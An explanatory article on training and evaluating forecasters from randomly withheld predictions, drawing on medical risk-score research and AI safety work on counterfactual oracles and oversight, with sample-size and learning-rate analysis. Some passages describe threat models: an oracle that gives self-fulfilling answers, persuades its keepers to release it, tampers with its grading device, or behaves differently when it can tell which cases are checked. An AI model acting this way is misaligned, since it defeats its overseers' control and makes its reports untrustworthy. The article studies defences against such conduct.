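# Learning from Forecasts Withheld at Random: How Much Data, at What Cost

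## Why would a forecaster's predictions be withheld at random?

Random withholding is a way to train and check a forecaster whose forecasts influence the events they predict. Its operators hide a small, randomly chosen share of the forecasts from everyone who could act on them, wait to see what happens, and correct the forecaster using only those cases. The forecaster may be a formula that estimates a patient's risk of disease or an AI system that answers questions about the future. Researchers in both medical statistics and AI safety have proposed the method.

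Withholding predictions at random becomes necessary once people use them. If a doctor treats a patient because of a high risk score and the patient stays well, the hospital's records show a good outcome for a high-risk patient. A new forecaster fitted to those records will predict low risk for such patients.

### How a forecast changes its own label

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a forecaster is trained to match. Pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy that endangers both mother and fetus, shows how a forecast can corrupt its own label. Taking aspirin through the second and third trimesters lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors do not give it to everyone. The ASPRE score, a formula that estimates risk from early ultrasound scans, helps them choose whom to treat. The score needs updating over time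 because the population of pregnant women changes, as does the link between scan results and risk, which statisticians call drift. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues examine what would happen if someone refitted the score in the obvious way.

In one example, 60% of women with a particular set of scan results develop pre-eclampsia under usual care, with no risk score in use, even though some already receive aspirin as a precaution. Once a score flags these women, doctors prescribe aspirin to nearly all of them, and the rate falls to 2%. A statistician then refits the score to recent records, and the new score gives these women a 2% risk. Doctors now see no reason for special attention, and the rate rises to 70%. This is worse than the original 60%, presumably because a reassuring score also leads doctors to stop the precautionary aspirin.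 Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the effect somewhat exaggerated. A weaker drug would produce a smaller error of the same kind.

The untouched outcome is what happens in a case when nobody who could act on the forecast sees it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write its probability as *f*(*x*) for a patient with features *x*, and write *g*(*x*; ρ) for the probability of the same event when a score ρ guides decisions. In the example, *f* is 60%, while *g* is 2% under the original score and 70% under the refitted one. Because *g* depends on the score in use, a forecaster fitted to *g* describes outcomes under the old score, and these can change once the new forecaster replaces it. A withheld set measures *f*, which does not depend on the score.

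"Untouched" refers only to the forecast. Women whose score stays hidden still see their doctors, and some still get aspirin. Patients who had a score and went untreated therefore can't substitute for a withheld set, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues rule out this shortcut. Doctors leave a patient untreated because they judge her safe, often for reasons that aren't in any record, so her outcome is little guide to what would happen to the patients they chose to treat.

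### What happens when the refitting repeats

Naive updating means retraining a forecaster on outcomes that its own earlier forecasts helped to shape. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed its effects over many rounds in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. A small calculation of the same form shows the mechanism. Suppose patients' risk is 60% without the care that forecasts prompt, and each percentage point of forecast risk prompts enough care to cut the true risk by half a point. Statisticians fit the first score before anyone has a score to act on, and get 60%. Care then lowers the risk to 30%, which becomes the second score. That lower score prompts less care, so the risk rises to 45%, and later rounds give 37.5% and about 41% as the scores settle towards 40%. At 40%, the score is correct for patients who have received the care it prompts, but it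 understates their risk without that care by a third. If each point of forecast risk instead cut the true risk by a full point, the scores would alternate between 60% and zero for as long as the refitting continued.

Liley and colleagues proved the general version. Because a higher score prompts more intervention, each new score is a decreasing function of the last, and refitting leaves exactly one value unchanged. If interventions respond weakly enough to scores, and risk to interventions, the scores converge on that value. If the function's slope there is −1 or steeper, they end up swinging between two values. The proof assumes that every refit is perfect, with no error from small samples, so a larger database would not stop the swings.

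The contamination also distorts any check of the forecaster's accuracy. If people act on a score and prevent many of the events it forecast, the score will look inaccurate. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the fitting procedure improves from one round to the next but the measured performance does not, and they point out that the people in charge might then reject a better update. Naive updating does no harm where nobody acts on the forecast, for instance when a surgeon uses a score only to tell a patient what to expect. It is also defensible where people only want accurate predictions of what happens with the forecast in use. Neither condition holds for a warning, which is meant to prompt action.

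### The procedure

With random withholding, each case goes through the following steps.

1. The forecaster computes a forecast from the features of the case, and the system stores that forecast where nothing can alter it.
2. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a source that the forecaster can neither read nor predict.
3. If the number falls below ε, the withholding probability that the operators set in advance, the system hides the forecast from everyone who could act on it. Otherwise it delivers the forecast as usual.
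4. The operators wait for the outcome. In a withheld case people do whatever they would have done without a forecast.
5. The training procedure compares stored forecasts with outcomes in the withheld cases, and adjusts the forecaster on those cases only.

The withheld cases form the withheld set, which the medical literature calls the holdout set. The rest are shown cases. Because cases are assigned to the two groups at random, the relation between features and outcomes that no forecast has influenced, as measured in the withheld set, holds for all cases, up to sampling error. If staff picked which cases to withhold, they would probably hide the forecasts that seemed least important, and the forecaster would then learn only about mild cases.

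The random draw comes after the forecast so that the forecast cannot depend on it. A forecaster that had some sign of which cases would count for training could be careful on those and careless, or worse, on the rest. If the forecast is stored before the draw, good performance on withheld cases has to carry over to shown ones. Drawing afterward is a convenient way to guarantee this, but not the only one. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an undated post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the system flips its coin before it predicts, and the argument still holds as long as the predictor cannot tell how the coin landed. The order hardly matters for a fixed regression formula, which has no input through which the draw could affect it, so the medical proposals do not compute a held-out patient's score.

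Withholding a forecast can also fail if the operators then put the same question to a second system, because people act on the second answer and that influences the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explicitly forbid this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Two rival services that independently choose at random which forecasts to withhold would have the same problem unintentionally, since each would train on cases in which people had seen the other's forecast.

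### Two origins

Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with a much more dangerous forecaster than a risk score. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Training normally rewards it for accuracy, and if people read its answers, it can earn that reward with an answer that makes itself come true. For example, a trusted forecast that a company will fail may ruin the company. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and the answer that earns the most reward is one that persuades its keepers to release it.

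Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only on occasions when nobody sees its answer. They call such an occasion an erasure event, *E*. On most occasions the system shuts the oracle down with zero reward, and only afterwards do people read the answer. On an erasure event an automatic system keeps the answer hidden, waits for the true value *F*, and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule, which is a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is one such rule. The reward is therefore

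*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 on an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the scoring rule. Since nobody reads *o* when *E* occurs, *o* cannot affect *F* on the only occasions that count. The best answer is then the expected value of *F* given erasure, which is the untouched outcome.

In a toy experiment, a small neural network predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Withholding a prediction leaves the company's profit unchanged, while publishing it changes the profit to 70% of the untouched profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 makes 7.8 if the network publishes a prediction of 6. Training on withheld cases drove the error on those cases to zero. The error on published cases stayed well above zero, because the network still predicted 6 for a company that then made 7.8. Training on published outcomes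 would have pulled the network toward the one prediction that comes true when published, which for this company is 10.5, or 75% above the untouched profit.

A warning is meant to produce a gap like the one between 6 and 7.8, though for a company's profit that gap may look like a defect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn into self-negating prophecies. A forecast of 60% followed by a rate of 2% is a success of this kind.

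Christiano arrived at the same structure by considering the cost of human supervision. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, the Future of Life Institute listed a $50,000 grant recommendation for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight" in September 2016. In his scheme, a machine that makes many decisions consults a person on a tiny random fraction of them, say one in 100,000, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, presents this as ordinary supervised learning, except that any case the system handles may be chosen at random as a training case after the system has decided. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, its training cases cannot differ noticeably from the cases it meets in use. He expects this to be overkill for most present-day work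 but values it as a low-overhead, nearly watertight solution for extreme cases.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) connected the two ideas by pointing out that Armstrong's "erasure" just means that the current case has been picked for training. In Dai's account, the forecast must also have no influence on how the label is produced, and learning must continue throughout use so that the forecaster can adapt when the world changes.

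Dai also thought the claim that such oracles are safe was too strong. Random withholding removes the reward for self-fulfilling answers, but training might still produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy on the case at hand. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that the grading system is a physical device that a capable enough oracle could try to tamper with, and Dai conceded part of the point. These objections matter for a superintelligent oracle but very little for a risk score, which cannot tamper with anything.

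The medical work began with the problem of naive updating, not with an adversary. Liley and colleagues listed the hold-out set among several ways to avoid that problem. In each period, nobody calculates the score for some patients, and the next score is fitted to those patients. If they are chosen at random, Liley and colleagues observed, the arrangement resembles a clinical trial and shows the effect of the score and the care it prompts. They also noted that the held-out patients lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed the suggestion into a full method and argued that it often has no competitive alternative. Nobody can recover *f* without error from outcomes under *g* alone, and in a clinic it is hard to establish how much the score influenced a decision, even when the decision is on record.

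In Christiano's scheme, the supervisor's time is scarce, and the people affected by a decision lose little when a human reviews it. In medicine, collecting the label takes almost no extra work, since the hospital will learn the outcome anyway, but a patient whose forecast is withheld goes without a warning.

### A running example

A hypothetical service illustrates the second kind of cost. It issues 1,000,000 forecasts a year of some harmful event. When nobody sees a forecast, the event occurs in 2% of cases, or 20,000 a year. Showing a well-trained forecast prevents an average of 0.002 events per case, so showing every forecast would prevent 2,000 events a year and leave 18,000.

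The event rate among shown cases is then 1.8%, close to 2%, but training on everything would still bias the forecaster because the prevented events are not spread evenly. Suppose people act only on the highest tenth of forecasts, where the risk would be 10% if no one acted. All 2,000 prevented events fall among those 100,000 cases and lower their event rate to 8%. Naive updating would teach the forecaster to understate the risk by a fifth in the cases where warnings help, while its forecasts for the other nine-tenths would be right.

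If the service sets ε at 1%, it withholds 10,000 forecasts a year and shows 990,000. It keeps 99% of its use but only 1% of its labels, and about 20 events happen that warnings would have prevented. About 200 events will occur among the withheld cases, and the service must use those 200 both to learn to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones and to check whether it has succeeded. At ε = 0.1%, withholding leads to about 2 preventable events a year and provides about 20 events to learn from. But the figure of 0.002 events prevented per case assumes a well-trained forecaster. A service that withholds too few forecasts to train one will prevent fewer events among the hundreds of thousands of people who do get its warnings.

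## How precisely can a few withheld forecasts measure accuracy?

Checking a forecaster on withheld cases is easier to analyse than training it, because the forecaster stays fixed and we only need to work out how far the measured results differ from the truth by chance. Learning from the same few cases adds further errors.

### The error in an event rate

The simplest thing to measure is how often the event happens when nobody sees a forecast. Suppose each withheld case has an event with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and record the outcome as 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The variance of one outcome, its average squared distance from the mean, is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent outcomes divides the variance by *n*. The standard error (SE), which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of the result. A service that withholds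 a share ε of *N* forecasts has *n* = ε*N* withheld cases, so

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (ε*N*) ).

The error is therefore proportional to 1/√ε. Withholding a tenth as many forecasts makes the error about 3.2 times as large, and halving it requires withholding four times as many.

In a year at ε = 1%, the hypothetical service withholds forecasts in 10,000 cases, so the standard error on its 2% event rate is 0.14 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, here between 1.73% and 2.27%. At ε = 0.1%, with 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.44 points and the range is about 1.1% to 2.9%. The 990,000 shown cases at ε = 1% would give a standard error of only 0.013 points, but they measure the event rate when forecasts are in use, not the rate when they are withheld.

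### Why events count for more than cases

An error of 0.14 percentage points is small for a rate of 2% but too large to be useful for a rate of 0.1%, so it helps to divide the standard error by *p*, which gives a relative error of √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). The product *np* is the expected number of events, and 1 − *p* is close to 1 when events are rare, so the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of events. It is about 7% with the 200 events that the service expects in a year at ε = 1%, and about 22% with the 20 it expects at ε = 0.1%. A service with 1,000,000 withheld cases and an event rate of 0.02% would also expect 200 events, so its relative error would be about the same as that of a service with 10,000 cases and a rate of 2%.

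For this reason, researchers who test medical risk scores often treat the number of events as the real size of their sample, as *External validation of clinical prediction models* points out. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) studied how many events such a test needs, using six formulas that predict heart disease or diabetes. From the records of more than two million British patients, they drew random samples with between 5 and 1,000 events, 10,000 samples of each size. They then compared each formula's measured performance in the samples with its performance in the whole database. With few events, the measurements varied widely. The confidence intervals for how well a formula ranks patients became trustworthy only as the number of events approached 200. They recommend at least 100 events and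 ideally 200 or more. The hypothetical service reaches 200 events in a year at ε = 1%, but at 0.1% it needs five years to reach 100.

Published tests often fall far short of this. Collins and colleagues describe one that rated a surgical risk score at 0.95 for ranking patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, based on eight deaths among 155 patients. Another test had a single event and produced a rating of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The usual formulas estimate the error from the sample itself, so a sample with almost no events can appear to have almost no error.

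### Calibration among the highest risks

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it forecasts, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk have the event. For a warning service, calibration matters most at the top of the range, where cases are fewest. Suppose the riskiest 1% of the service's cases number 10,000 a year and would have a 20% risk if nobody saw a forecast. At ε = 1%, the service withholds forecasts for 100 of them, and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 points. The measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 12% to 28%, so a forecaster that put the risk at 14% would have a good chance of passing the year's check. At ε = 0.1%, the service withholds forecasts for only 10 of these cases, with two expected events, and the check is nearly useless.

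Simulations show the same scatter. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a covid-19 risk score, assuming the score was perfectly calibrated. Each test had 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a forecast below 5%, the measured calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30%, and at a forecast of 90% they ranged from about 60% to 100%. Riley and colleagues treat rules such as "100 events" as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the forecasts are distributed. They recommend choosing an acceptable confidence interval width first and calculating the sample size from it.

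A very small group of forecasts can also show a pattern that arose by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares three language models' forecasts, the best-calibrated model's calibration curve spikes between 50% and 60%. Only three questions fell in that range, and all three turned out "yes". If each had a 55% chance, that would happen about one time in six. More data may not be enough to measure accuracy at the top of the range. For one heart-disease formula, Collins and colleagues found that even samples with 1,000 events did not fully reveal how much the formula overestimated the highest risks.

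### Telling two forecasters apart

Calibration alone cannot rank forecasters, because a forecaster that gives every case the average risk of 2% is calibrated but useless as a warning. The Brier score solves this by scoring each forecast as (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward their oracle with the negative of this score. If the true risk is *f*, the expected score is (*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The second term comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster, so the expected gap between two forecasters' scores depends only on how far each one's forecasts are from the true risks.

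These gaps are small when events are rare. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains, a forecaster that always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*). For the hypothetical service, that is 0.0196. A forecaster that can identify the riskiest tenth of cases, and correctly gives them a 10% risk and the rest 1.1%, has an expected score of 0.0189. That is an improvement of only 0.0007, even though the riskiest tenth accounts for half of all events.

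For the same reason, an average over mixed questions can hide skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls* gives the example of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gets every rare event right but guesses on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.1 and looks clearly better. *Pitfalls* recommends reporting calibration and a logarithmic score alongside the Brier score.

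Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. To find the power of a comparison, the operators score both forecasters on the same withheld cases and take the difference in each case. Let the standard deviation of these differences (the typical amount by which one case departs from the average) be 0.05, and let the true average gap be 0.001. With *n* cases the standard error of the average is 0.05/√*n*. By the usual convention a gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and for an 80% chance of clearing that bar the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

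*n* = (2.8 × 0.05 / 0.001)² = 19,600.

That takes two years at ε = 1% and twenty at 0.1%. Halving the gap would quadruple both.

The answer depends on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, and 0.05 is a generous allowance for noise. With a 2% event rate it fits two forecasters that disagree sharply, for instance one that gives 20% and another that gives almost nothing in the cases where the event strikes. Forecasters that agree more closely have less noise between them, but usually a smaller gap as well. The same formula gives these figures for the hypothetical service:

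| Question | Withheld cases needed | Years at ε = 1% | Years at ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does identifying the riskiest tenth beat a constant 2% forecast? | 3,700 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Is 8% the wrong forecast for the riskiest tenth, if their risk is 10%? | 17,600 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Does one forecaster beat another by 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.05? | 19,600 | 2 | 20 |
| Do the forecasts prevent 0.002 events per case? | 38,400 | 3.8 | 38 |
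| Does 10% score better than 8% for the riskiest tenth? | 70,600 | 7.1 | 71 |

The two rows about 8% and 10% concern the error that naive updating would cause in this service. Showing that 8% is wrong takes less than two years at ε = 1%. Showing that 10% earns a better Brier score than 8% takes seven years, because the two forecasts score equally well if the true rate is 9%. The data must therefore distinguish the true rate of 10% from 9%, not just from 8%. An operator worried about a particular error should test for it directly rather than wait for it to show up in the overall score.

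A test with low power also misleads when it finds a significant difference. After one year at ε = 0.1%, the comparison with a true gap of 0.001 has a standard error of 0.0016, so a measured gap is significant only if it is at least 0.0031. Any improvement that reaches significance will therefore look at least three times as large as it is. Testing many candidates on the same withheld cases makes this worse. If twenty replacements were all exactly as good as the current forecaster, and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significantly better.

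### The advertising experiments

The table's row on prevented events is about whether the service does any good. The withheld cases serve as the control group of an experiment, with an event rate of 2% against 1.8% among the shown cases. After a year at ε = 1%, this difference of 0.2 points is less than one and a half standard errors, so the service could prevent 2,000 events a year without being able to prove it.

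Advertisers have the same difficulty in a worse form. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments, with campaigns costing $2.8 million in total, in which large American retailers and financial firms showed advertisements to some people and not to others. In a typical campaign, average spending per customer over the test period was $7, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. If half of any extra spending is profit, a campaign that cost 14 cents per person and earned a 25% return would raise spending by 35 cents. With *N* people in each group, the expected gap between the groups is √(*N*/2) × 0.35/75 standard errors. With a million people per group this is 3.3, which is enough to detect the effect reliably. With 100,000 it is 1.04, and the advertiser would fail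 to detect any effect 74% of the time.

In the hypothetical service, the effect is 0.002 events and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the ratio of effect to standard deviation is about three times as large as the advertisers'. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so an advertiser needs about nine times as many people for this reason alone.

Only three of the 25 advertising experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from no return. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times as large to distinguish a 10% return from zero. For the financial firms, which were counting new accounts that about one person in a thousand opened, the median was 1,241 times. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report a median confidence interval more than 100 percentage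 points wide and conclude that an informative experiment can easily require over 10 million person-weeks.

They still prefer experiments to simple comparisons of viewers with non-viewers. Advertisers target likely customers, and if those people are even 10% more likely to buy anyway, such a comparison can be wrong by 600 times the true effect. A service would run the same risk if it compared people who saw its warnings with people who did not see them for reasons other than random withholding. A small random control group gives an uncertain answer, but its errors are due to chance, so more data will reduce them.

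### Clustered outcomes and late ones

The calculations so far assume independent outcomes. A storm or a price shock can affect many cases at once, and then each case adds less information. If every pair of *m* outcomes has correlation *r*, the variance of their sum consists of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *r* times as large as a variance. The variance of their average is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent outcomes. Statisticians call this factor the design effect.

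Correlation between cases matters most when operators must withhold forecasts from whole groups, perhaps because neighbours pass warnings on to each other. Suppose the service's 10,000 withheld cases are 100 neighbourhoods of 100 people, with a correlation of 0.02 within each. The design effect is 2.98, so the standard error on the 2% rate rises from 0.14 to 0.24 percentage points, about the same as with 3,400 independent cases.

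Withholding case by case at random spreads out the withheld cases, which reduces the problem. If outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.02, ε = 1% withholds about 27 cases a day and the design effect is about 1.5. At ε = 0.1%, fewer than three cases a day are withheld and the design effect is close to 1. A larger ε adds cases but not days, so with this correlation one year's data would leave an error of about 0.10 percentage points in the long-run event rate even if the service withheld every forecast. Drawing cases from a longer period would help more than raising ε.

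Outcomes can also arrive late. The formulas that Collins and colleagues tested predict the risk of disease over ten years. A service that withheld such forecasts at ε = 1% would need two years to collect 19,600 cases and another ten to learn the last of the outcomes. Withholding more forecasts would shorten only the two years of collection, and the operators may have replaced the forecaster long before they know how accurate it was.

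Scoring only the forecasts that have resolved so far would include too many events. An event can occur in the third year of a ten-year forecast, but nobody can confirm its absence until the tenth. Collins and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that corrects for incomplete follow-up. Operators could also have the forecaster predict one-year risk and score that, provided the features that predict early events also predict late ones.

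### Five price spikes

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into most of these problems at once in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, which tested whether a language model that reads official market notices could improve forecasts of sudden price rises in Australia's electricity market. After fixing their models, they scored them on a "holdout" of 64 days of past prices that they had not yet examined. They withheld no forecasts, whereas the patients in the holdout set of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues get no risk score. The study is therefore evidence about measuring rare events, but not about the cost of withholding.

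The test included 30,720 forecasts for each of two horizons, one hour and 24 hours, across five regions, but only five spikes began in those 64 days, on three dates in October. Because neighbouring forecasts covered overlapping periods, the five spikes made "yes" the right answer for 480 of the 24-hour forecasts. Lin and colleagues divided the period into 22 three-day blocks to allow for clustering, and all 480 forecasts fell within two of them.

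Lin and colleagues had planned for low power, but the test had even less than they expected. By replaying older forecasts in 64-day windows, they estimated that the test at 24 hours would typically detect only a reduction of 4.9% or more in the Brier score, while the improvement in development had been 1.65%. The windows behind that estimate had at least 80 "yes" cases at the one-hour horizon, and the actual test had 20. The language model's features lowered the 24-hour score by 0.37%, with a confidence interval from 9.74% worse to 1.39% better. Lin and colleagues conclude that the test neither established an effect nor ruled one out. They warn that even this interval mostly reflects how often the resampling happened to draw the two blocks that contained spikes.

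They advise sizing such a test by the expected number of events rather than by calendar time, and using the same definition of an event in planning as in the test. An early projection of 20 to 34 spikes had used a different definition. The market had also become calmer, and the share of 24-hour forecasts followed by a spike fell from 14.0% in the development data to 1.56% in the test. If the event rate in the hypothetical service fell by the same factor of nine, a year at ε = 1% would yield about 22 events instead of 200.

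## How much slower is learning from withheld forecasts alone?

A forecaster that learns only from withheld cases sees one outcome for every 1/ε forecasts it makes. In a stable world, it needs 1/ε times as long to become as accurate as a forecaster that could learn from every case. In a changing world, it never becomes as accurate, because its oldest cases go out of date while it waits for new ones.

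### Choosing among candidate forecasters

Learning theorists call this problem label-efficient prediction. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) analysed it in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*. A learner makes a forecast in each of *T* rounds and can draw on *K* candidate forecasters. A loss between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, measures how wrong each forecast was. The learner sees a round's outcome only if it asks, and it can ask a limited number of times.

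The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever candidate did best over all *T* rounds. It is the extra loss from not knowing the best candidate in advance. The average regret is the regret divided by *T*. If the learner averages a Brier score of 0.0195 over a year and the best candidate averages 0.0189, the average regret is 0.0006.

A standard method gives each candidate a weight and follows one candidate at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. All the weights start out equal. After a withheld case, the method multiplies each candidate's weight by exp(−*ηℓ*/ε), where *ℓ* is the candidate's loss on that case and *η* is a learning rate. After a shown case, it leaves the weights alone. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) use the same update in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*. Dividing the loss by ε makes each withheld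 case stand in for the shown cases around it. The expected total regret is then at most

ln *K* / *η* + *ηT* / (2ε).

The first term is the cost of starting out with no idea which candidate is best, and a faster learning rate reduces it. The other term is the cost of overreacting to single cases. It grows with the learning rate, and it is 1/ε times as large as it would be if the learner saw every outcome. The best compromise is *η* = √(2ε ln *K* / *T*), which gives an average regret of at most

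√(2 ln *K* / (ε*T*)).

The bound depends on ε and *T* only through their product ε*T*, the number of withheld cases. At ε = 1%, the learner therefore needs 100 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as it would if every forecast were withheld. Going from 20 candidates to 400 raises the bound by only 41%.

No method could do much better in the worst case. Castro and colleagues quote a lower bound from the 2005 paper: for some problems, any learner that sees *m* outcomes in *n* rounds has an expected regret of at least a constant times *n*√(ln(*K* − 1)/*m*). They also note that the best worst-case rule for deciding when to look at an outcome is to choose at random, regardless of what has happened so far, as random withholding does. The theory assumes that forecasts do not influence outcomes, but it still applies if the loss in every round is measured against the outcome that would have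 occurred without the forecast, even when people saw the forecast and acted on it.

The guarantee is weak for the hypothetical service. With 20 candidates and a year at ε = 1%, the bound on average regret is 0.024, which is more than the Brier score of a forecaster that always predicts 2%. The bound is loose because it covers every possible sequence of outcomes, including one designed to mislead the learner. If the cases come from a stable population, 3,700 withheld cases are usually enough to show that a forecaster that identifies the riskiest tenth of cases beats one that always predicts 2%.

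### When errors fall as 1/*n*

Operators usually fit a forecaster's parameters to data instead of picking a forecaster from a list. In a stable population, the extra squared error from fitting a fixed number of parameters falls roughly as *A*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training cases and *A* grows with the number of parameters.

Suppose the service sorts its cases into 50 equal groups by their features and uses each group's event rate among withheld cases as its forecast. Five of the groups make up the riskiest tenth, with a 10% risk, and the other 45 have a risk of 1.1%. Each group has *n*/50 withheld cases, so the average squared error of its measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n*/50), where *p* is the group's risk. Averaged over all the groups, this is about 0.94/*n*. The service's Brier score will be worse by this amount, on average, than if it forecast the true risks.

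After a year, the extra error is about 0.00009 at ε = 1% and 0.0009 at ε = 0.1%. The service gains 0.0007 by telling the riskiest tenth from the rest, so at ε = 0.1% its forecasts would still score worse than a constant forecast of 2%. It needs about 1,300 withheld cases to break even, which takes seven weeks at ε = 1% and sixteen months at ε = 0.1%.

At ε = 1%, a 1/*n* error is 100 times as large at a given date as it would be if the learner saw every outcome, while the regret bound is 10 times as large. For both, reaching a given level takes 100 times as long.

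### The noise in a weighted update

Many forecasters learn one case at a time. After each outcome, the training procedure moves the parameters by a small step *g* in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the procedure learns only from withheld cases, it can divide each step by ε to make up for the cases it skips. The average step per forecast is then ε × *g*/ε = *g*, the same as with full data. The average squared step (the second moment) is ε × (*g*/ε)² = *g*²/ε, which is 1/ε times as large as with full data.

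A forecaster might estimate a single event rate by moving its estimate a thousandth of the way toward each new outcome. With full data, an event raises an estimate of 2% to 2.1%. At ε = 1%, each withheld case has a weight of 100, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way and one withheld event raises it to 11.8%. The typical long-run error is then 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself, compared with 0.3 points with full data. At ε = 0.1%, the weight is 1,000, and the estimate jumps to 0% or 100% after every withheld case.

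Operators can remove the extra noise by multiplying the learning rate by ε, but this exactly cancels the weight. The estimate again moves a thousandth of the way per withheld case and takes 100 times as many forecasts to adjust. When every case has the same chance of being withheld, the weight has the same effect as changing the learning rate. It is needed only when the chances differ, because without it the forecaster would fit best the kinds of case that operators withhold most often.

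### Zero reward or no update?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives the oracle a reward of zero whenever people see its answer. AI safety researchers have disagreed about how these zeros affect learning. Some suspect that 99 meaningless zeros for every real score could mislead the oracle so badly that it never learns, and they would rather skip the update when an answer is shown. Others think a zero reward has the same effect as skipping the update, or at worst slows learning. Which view is right depends on the learning algorithm.

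If the algorithm adjusts its parameters along the gradient of the score itself, the two options are identical, because a zero that does not depend on the answer has a gradient of zero and leaves the parameters unchanged. The small network in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment learns only from withheld cases, and they plot its error against the number of withheld cases rather than all questions, so the plot doesn't show the delay. At ε = 1%, each case on the horizontal axis would take about 100 questions.

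Reinforcement learning instead tries out answers and makes an answer more likely if its reward was above a baseline, often the average reward so far. The zeros affect both the reward and the baseline. They do not bias the average update, but they multiply its noise by roughly 1 + (1 − ε)*m*²/*V*, where *m* and *V* are the mean and variance of the score on withheld cases. For the hypothetical service, the Brier score is close to zero in most cases and close to one when an unexpected event occurs, so *V* is much larger than *m*² and the zeros add only about 2% to the noise. For questions whose forecasts all lie near 40% or 60%, the zeros would make the noise about seven times as large.

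An algorithm that keeps a running average score for each answer and repeats the best one can get stuck on a bad answer. Suppose it has two possible answers, which would score 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale where higher is better. It tries both a few times on shown cases, and both averages are zero. Whichever answer it gives in the first withheld case then has the only positive average, so the algorithm repeats that answer forever, even if it is the one that scores 0.1. If the algorithm ignored shown cases, a rule that it must test every answer once would fix the problem, because the other answer would still count as untested.

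Skipping is therefore at least as good as giving zero reward in all of these cases. It also loses no information, since a reward that is the same for every answer doesn't indicate which answer is right.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest learning more from each withheld occasion by asking the oracle several questions at once and rewarding it with the sum of its scores if the occasion is withheld. An oracle that forecasts one company's profit could also forecast the profits of 50 others that nobody is asking about. The extra labels require no extra work if someone records the outcomes anyway, but they give less information than 50 independent labels if the companies' profits tend to rise and fall together.

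### The lasting cost of drift

A service that learns only from withheld forecasts, and withholds few of them, has to use older data to get enough cases, and older cases are less like current ones. If it learned from every case, it could train on recent data alone.

Let *W* be the training window, the number of recent forecasts whose withheld cases the service trains on. The window contains ε*W* withheld cases, so the error from noise is *A*/(ε*W*). Let *L* be the drift rate, the typical change in the true risk from one forecast to the next. The oldest cases in the window are out of date by *LW*, so drift adds a squared error of at most *L*²*W*². The total is

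error = *A*/(ε*W*) + *L*²*W*².

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the other one. Setting the derivative with respect to *W* to zero gives *W* = (*A*/(2ε*L*²))^(1/3), and substituting this back in gives

lowest error ≈ 1.9 × (*AL*/ε)^(2/3).

A service that withholds a tenth as many forecasts should use a window about 2.2 times as long, and its error will remain 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as large however long it runs. The error depends on *L* and ε only through *L*/ε, so a service that learns only from the one forecast in a hundred it withholds has the same error as a forecaster that sees every outcome in a world that changes 100 times as fast.

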